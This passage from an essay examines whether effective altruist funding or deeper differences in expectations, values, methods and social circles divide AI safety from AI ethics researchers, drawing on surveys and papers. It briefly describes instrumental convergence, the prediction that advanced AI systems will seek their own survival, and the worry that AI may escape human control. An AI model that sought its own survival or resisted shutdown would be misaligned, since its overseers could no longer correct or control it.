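David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has made an accusation similar to the critics'. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network backed by effective altruist billionaires (Fortune, 2025). He named Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried and relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, whose totals AI ethics researchers can also use.

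Bankman-Fried's fund closed in 2022, so he could hardly have been paying for a campaign in 2025. More importantly, if EA money had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, people should be most afraid of losing control of it. Hoes and Gilardi found more concern about misinformation, bias and lost jobs, on which the safety donors have spent comparatively little. People may distrust AI because they have noticed its effects on their work and their news.

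Sacks also opposes the regulation that Gebru and Crawford want. They accuse the donors of distracting governments from regulating companies, while he accuses the donors of encouraging regulation. Fortune (2026) describes an administration that favours deregulation and treats calls for stronger safety rules as giving up the race for AI dominance. A government that took his advice would drop both protections against biased hiring tools and reporting rules for powerful models, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order. The two accusations share some of the same facts about who gave money to whom, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because Sacks would have little to complain about if the donors had weakened regulation, as the AI ethics critics fear.

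Donors with a stake in the industry also fund think tanks. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reported that Simone Coxe, a major Democratic donor with a stake in the chip designer Nvidia, sits on the board of the Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI more lightly. The article shows that she could profit from the institute's work, but not that she chose its positions. Reporters have yet to show that kind of influence in the case of Horizon, too.

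## Differences in discipline, values and expectations about AI

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics would have disagreed about many things even if EA donors had never funded AI safety. The main alternative to the critics' explanation is that the two communities work separately because they expect different things from AI, want to protect different people, trust different kinds of evidence and belong to different social circles.

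Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the differences are real but that a stereotype exaggerates them. In the stereotype, ethics researchers care about social harms and dismiss excitement about recent AI as hype, while safety researchers care about extinction and see the problem as technical. Bristow and colleagues argue that both communities doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, worry about competition between them and support many of the same rules. Their essay draws on articles, open letters and social media posts, so it is a better guide to what people argue about than to how many hold each view.

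### How likely uncontrollable AI is

Bristow and colleagues think the disagreement may be rooted in different expectations about AI. Safety researchers generally believe that, if AI keeps developing, people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future.

Two donors with identical values could disagree about almost every grant solely because they estimate the risk from AI differently. Suppose a project would eliminate a thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. A donor who puts that risk at 10% would expect the project to save 800,000 lives, while one who puts it at one in a million would expect it to save eight and might do more good by paying someone to test hiring tools. Neither donor has to care about future generations to reach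 these answers.

The same belief affects whether people trust each other. To someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is close to impossible, a company executive who says he fears it may seem to be promoting his product.

Some of the disagreement is about how well AI works. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite an objection from a 2022 ethics paper that fears of losing control assume abilities that systems in use often lack. That claim was about the systems of the time and can be retested on each new generation of models. If expectations about AI are the main cause of the division, the two communities should move closer as evidence accumulates, whichever side it supports.

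Expectations about AI may not change quickly. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI's risks, finds that they differ mainly over causes and predictions and much less over morals. It also cites an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months and hardly came closer to agreement. But the analysis compares optimists with pessimists, and an ethics researcher who expects AI to do a lot of damage without ever escaping control fits neither group well.

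Contrary to the stereotype, both the political left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. The common labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading, as Bristow and colleagues point out, because discrimination will be around for a long time and a loss of control could do serious harm within a decade.

### Total welfare or the worst-off

Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, meaning that it tries to protect the interests of as many people as possible, including those not yet born. They describe the ethics agenda as prioritarian, which means giving extra weight to people who are badly off, or egalitarian, which means objecting to inequality itself.

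Suppose a government replaces its caseworkers with an automated benefits system. Ninety claimants get their money sooner and gain 3 units of welfare each, but the system wrongly cuts off the ten poorest, who lose 10 units each. Total welfare rises by 170 units, so a utilitarian with no better option would keep the system. A prioritarian who counts losses to the poorest three times as heavily would scrap it, because the weighted loss of 300 exceeds the gain of 270. They would disagree even if they agreed on all the facts about the system.

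However, values alone don't determine which community someone joins. A prioritarian who expects a catastrophe within ten years has good reason to work on preventing it, since the poorest people would have the least protection. A utilitarian who thinks a catastrophe is remote might do the most good by fixing the benefits system. Values and expectations reliably place someone in one community only when both favor it.

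The two communities also disagree about whether anyone should combine people's values. Many safety researchers train models on people's judgements of good and bad answers, a method called reward modelling. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 12 of the 32 papers that mostly reject the other field's approach deal with this subject, compared with about a tenth of the papers that ignore the other field. Some of the 32 question whether disputed values can become a single target for a machine, and a researcher who thinks they can't will have trouble collaborating on a better target.

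### What counts as evidence

AI ethics typically relies on evidence about real people and systems already in use, such as ProPublica's investigation of the software that judges used in defendants' cases. Safety researchers have no records of human extinction to study, so they depend more on forecasts, formal arguments and experiments that look for early signs of trouble.

Their forecasts of an AI catastrophe, which they often call "p(doom)", vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% from Yann LeCun, who long led Meta's AI research, about 50% from Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Yudkowsky. The paper breaks the risk into four probabilities, chooses values that roughly reproduce the experts' totals, and describes those values as "rough numerical guesses vaguely linked to the experts' narratives". A forecaster may still prefer a rough number to none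 when someone has to make a decision, while someone trained to study documented cases may conclude from the same range of estimates that the experts don't know.

In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of science, Johnson (2026) traces the quarrel to two theories of knowledge. Functionalists define an ability by what a system does, so they can test the system and score it. Constructivists think people build knowledge in a social setting, so they ask who designed the test and what the designers took for granted. If a hiring model scores 95% on a fairness test, a functionalist might compare it with rival models, while a constructivist might ask who decided what "fair" meant. Johnson thinks it "simplistic" to blame the divide on money and competition alone, though she says both contribute. She offers her account as one possible way to look at the dispute. Her argument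 is mostly philosophical, so it doesn't show how many researchers fit either description.

In a 2026 study, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. The survey sample included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (from fields such as psychology and social science), 25 who worked on governance and 10 on philosophy or ethical theory. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate methods for studying four risks. The methods included some with human subjects, such as testing a new feature with the people who would use it, and some without, such as running an automated benchmark.

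The table gives the difference between the two ratings, calculated by adding up the estimates in Bo and colleagues' statistical model. A positive number means researchers rated studies with human subjects as more useful.

| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction | +0.41 | +0.09 |
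| Programmers losing their skills | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Minority languages dying out | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers valued human-subject research about a third of a point less (P = 0.017), but they still rated it at least slightly higher than the alternatives for three of the four risks. They also collaborated less across disciplines than sociotechnical or governance researchers (P ≈ 0.001 for each comparison). Training seems to be part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 4, technical researchers gave an average of 1.9 for how much uncertainty about methods had kept them from studying people, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers.

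A third of a point is too small a difference to explain why two communities hardly write papers together. But Bo and colleagues expect the true gap to be larger. They recruited mainly through IASEAI, whose conference is meant to bring the fields together, so the people most hostile to other methods probably didn't take part. "Technical" also isn't the same as "safety", since it includes anyone who trains or evaluates models.

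The four groups did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the risks were, even the risk of extinction. In this sample, researchers' disciplines were more closely linked to their methods than to how worried they were. With only 93 people, though, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

Some technical researchers distrust other methods on principle. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers complaining that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that interviews and similar evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher answered such doubts by saying that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if you ask the right questions.

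The stereotype is also wrong about how the two fields treat evidence. Ethics researchers have done a lot of mathematical work on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 163 papers that bring the fields together or argue with the other side. About three-quarters of those from each field discuss what tests of AI systems can establish.

### Politics and social circles

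Someone who thinks the police already treat minorities unjustly may oppose face recognition even if it works equally well on every face, because it would make unjust policing more efficient. Someone who broadly trusts the police may think equal accuracy solves the problem. They can disagree about this without having an opinion about superintelligence, but the first person will probably feel more at home in AI ethics, where many researchers ask who holds power over a system.

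According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers criticise the safety community as a closed group of mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds. They think such a group will overlook harms that fall mainly on other people. Transformer describes a close social life among safety researchers in San Francisco, which would make this worse because people who share houses and friends hear fewer objections.

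Social standing can also affect which methods researchers use. A technical researcher told Bo et al. that she avoided human studies, which AI ethics uses, because her colleagues would then think "I am just here because I'm a woman". Her reason was unrelated to donors or the risk of extinction.

The evidence on politics is thinner than the evidence on methods. Bo and colleagues list among their study's limitations that they did not ask about respondents' political views in detail. The safety community also has allies in government from both parties, since the Washington Examiner found more Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices than in Democratic ones.

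### Hostility

People who have insulted each other in public are unlikely to write a paper together, whatever first divided them. Johnson describes arguments on social media and at conferences that sometimes became personal.

Ethics researchers have called safety researchers' concerns fearmongering, a fetish and a kind of religion, according to Bristow and colleagues. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". In June 2023, at the human-rights conference RightsCon, Gebru questioned whether fears of extinction deserved serious attention, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The paper adds that critics have made the case against these fears mostly in the media, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it systematically.

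Safety researchers and their supporters have been dismissive in return. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compares people who doubt the danger with science denialists and says they contradict a scientific consensus. That charge is odd, because well-known experts' estimates of the danger run from 0% to almost 100%. Yampolskiy does call the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and accepts that many are established AI researchers. In the title of a forum post, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, described arguments about distraction as "a thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics". Bristow and colleagues say that other people in the safety community have dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues" or gloated over their own press coverage. They withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every example.

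In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Roytburg and Miller treat support for the letter as a sign that the communities agree about unchecked AI development. But Bristow and colleagues report that it angered ethics researchers, who thought it ignored how the industry was already harming people. Both groups wanted to restrain the same companies, but they argued about the reasons.

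Published research is much milder. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to identify 1,254 instances in the 163 papers where a paper discussed a risk or a remedy. Only about 1.4% of these disputed the risk or rejected the remedy, though nobody checked the model's coding against independent human judgements. If the quarrel takes place mostly online, it may do most of its damage by discouraging students and potential co-authors before anyone starts on a paper.

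Money may have caused some of the hostility. Bristow and colleagues list grievances including that safety groups recruit more students, place more people in influential jobs and draw funding away from work on present harms. Some ethics researchers refuse EA money, so donors could not close the gap just by offering grants to both sides. But hostility would probably have existed anyway, since Crawford was mocking fears of superintelligence in 2016, before most of the grants.

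### The same division without EA money

If people who never received EA grants divide along the same lines, something other than the grants can divide them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. The table shows their average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Company staff |
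|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first column is weak evidence. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and every average in that column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. The other columns are more useful. Their averages for the first three statements are near the middle mainly because people disagreed with each other. Across the whole sample, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to form two clusters, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they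 may not be able to control. Since so few respondents were safety researchers, people at universities and companies must also disagree with each other. Field did not ask who had EA grants, but most NeurIPS authors probably don't.

Famous researchers with secure careers disagree just as sharply. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent years at Google, and Yann LeCun, who spent years at Meta, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Neither needed an EA grant to make a living, yet Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at about half and LeCun puts it at zero. The argument is also older than most of the grants. By May 2016 Roger Schank, a veteran AI researcher, had published a reply to Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists the reply among its sources, and the reply's web address contains the words "without having a clue what AI is", referring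 to Hawking's fear of AI.

These cases show that experts can disagree about uncontrollable AI without the influence of EA donors. They are weaker evidence about the division between AI safety and AI ethics. LeCun and Schank doubted the danger, but neither is known for studying discrimination, and Field's survey had no separate category for ethics researchers. People who fear catastrophe aren't all safety researchers either. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run companies that build AI, have mentioned probabilities of roughly 10–25%.

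A fuller test would need two communities that had formed separate workplaces and co-author networks without access to EA money. The closest examples are companies that assign work on bias and loss of control to different teams, but even there, EA ideas may have influenced who applied to the safety team.

### Whether money or culture came first

Critics reasonably respond that money and culture are not independent causes. Several views of AI's dangers were available in 2016, and donors chose which one people could be paid to work on. A student who feared catastrophe could later get a course, a fellowship and a job, while an equally able student who feared automated discrimination had fewer places to go. After ten years, the first view will have more full-time researchers, more papers and more confident young people, and an observer may mistake the result for a natural difference in culture.

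Field's results fit this answer in one respect, since the respondents who knew least about the safety community's ideas were also the least worried. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. If learning about such ideas makes people worry, then donors who pay for reading courses are helping to spread that worry. But people who already worry may read more about the subject.

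Money also affects which methods researchers can use. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000. A funder who wants many papers quickly will tend to favour the cheaper method, and in time students may see it as the normal one. A governance researcher said that even at IASEAI "the safety groups have money and presence".

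Funders outside EA also have this kind of power. Bo and colleagues give OpenAI and British government grant programmes as examples of funding that favours technical work. Supervisors can have the same effect without a grant. One student told the researchers that his or her adviser cared mainly about better benchmark scores and AGI, so the student planned to slip social questions into a doctorate that still looked like ordinary AI research.

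The reply to the critics is that donors backed people who already held these views. Karnofsky noted that in 2016 most groups working on the risks of advanced AI already had ties to effective altruism. But grants can keep people with these views in research without changing anyone's mind, as in the invented example of the 50 fellowships.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could extend the comparison of applicants who narrowly won or missed grants. They could record each applicant's values, trusted methods and estimate of catastrophic risk before funders decide, then follow both groups for several years.

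| What they find later | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Winners' views have moved away from losers' views | Grants change beliefs |
| Views are still alike, but more of the losers have left research | Grants decide which believers stay |
| Views, careers and co-authors are all still alike | The grants made little difference to these people |

The last result would still leave out students who picked up their views earlier, so researchers would also need to survey first-year students before a safety group opens at their university.

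A change in what donors pay for would also help show how much of the divide comes from funding. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees, who reviews grant applications, has seen funders begin to include sociotechnical research. If technical researchers start writing papers with sociologists when that money arrives and stop when it runs out, much of what looks like a difference in culture depends on funding. If they take the money but keep the same co-authors, their training and convictions probably do more than funding to keep the communities apart.
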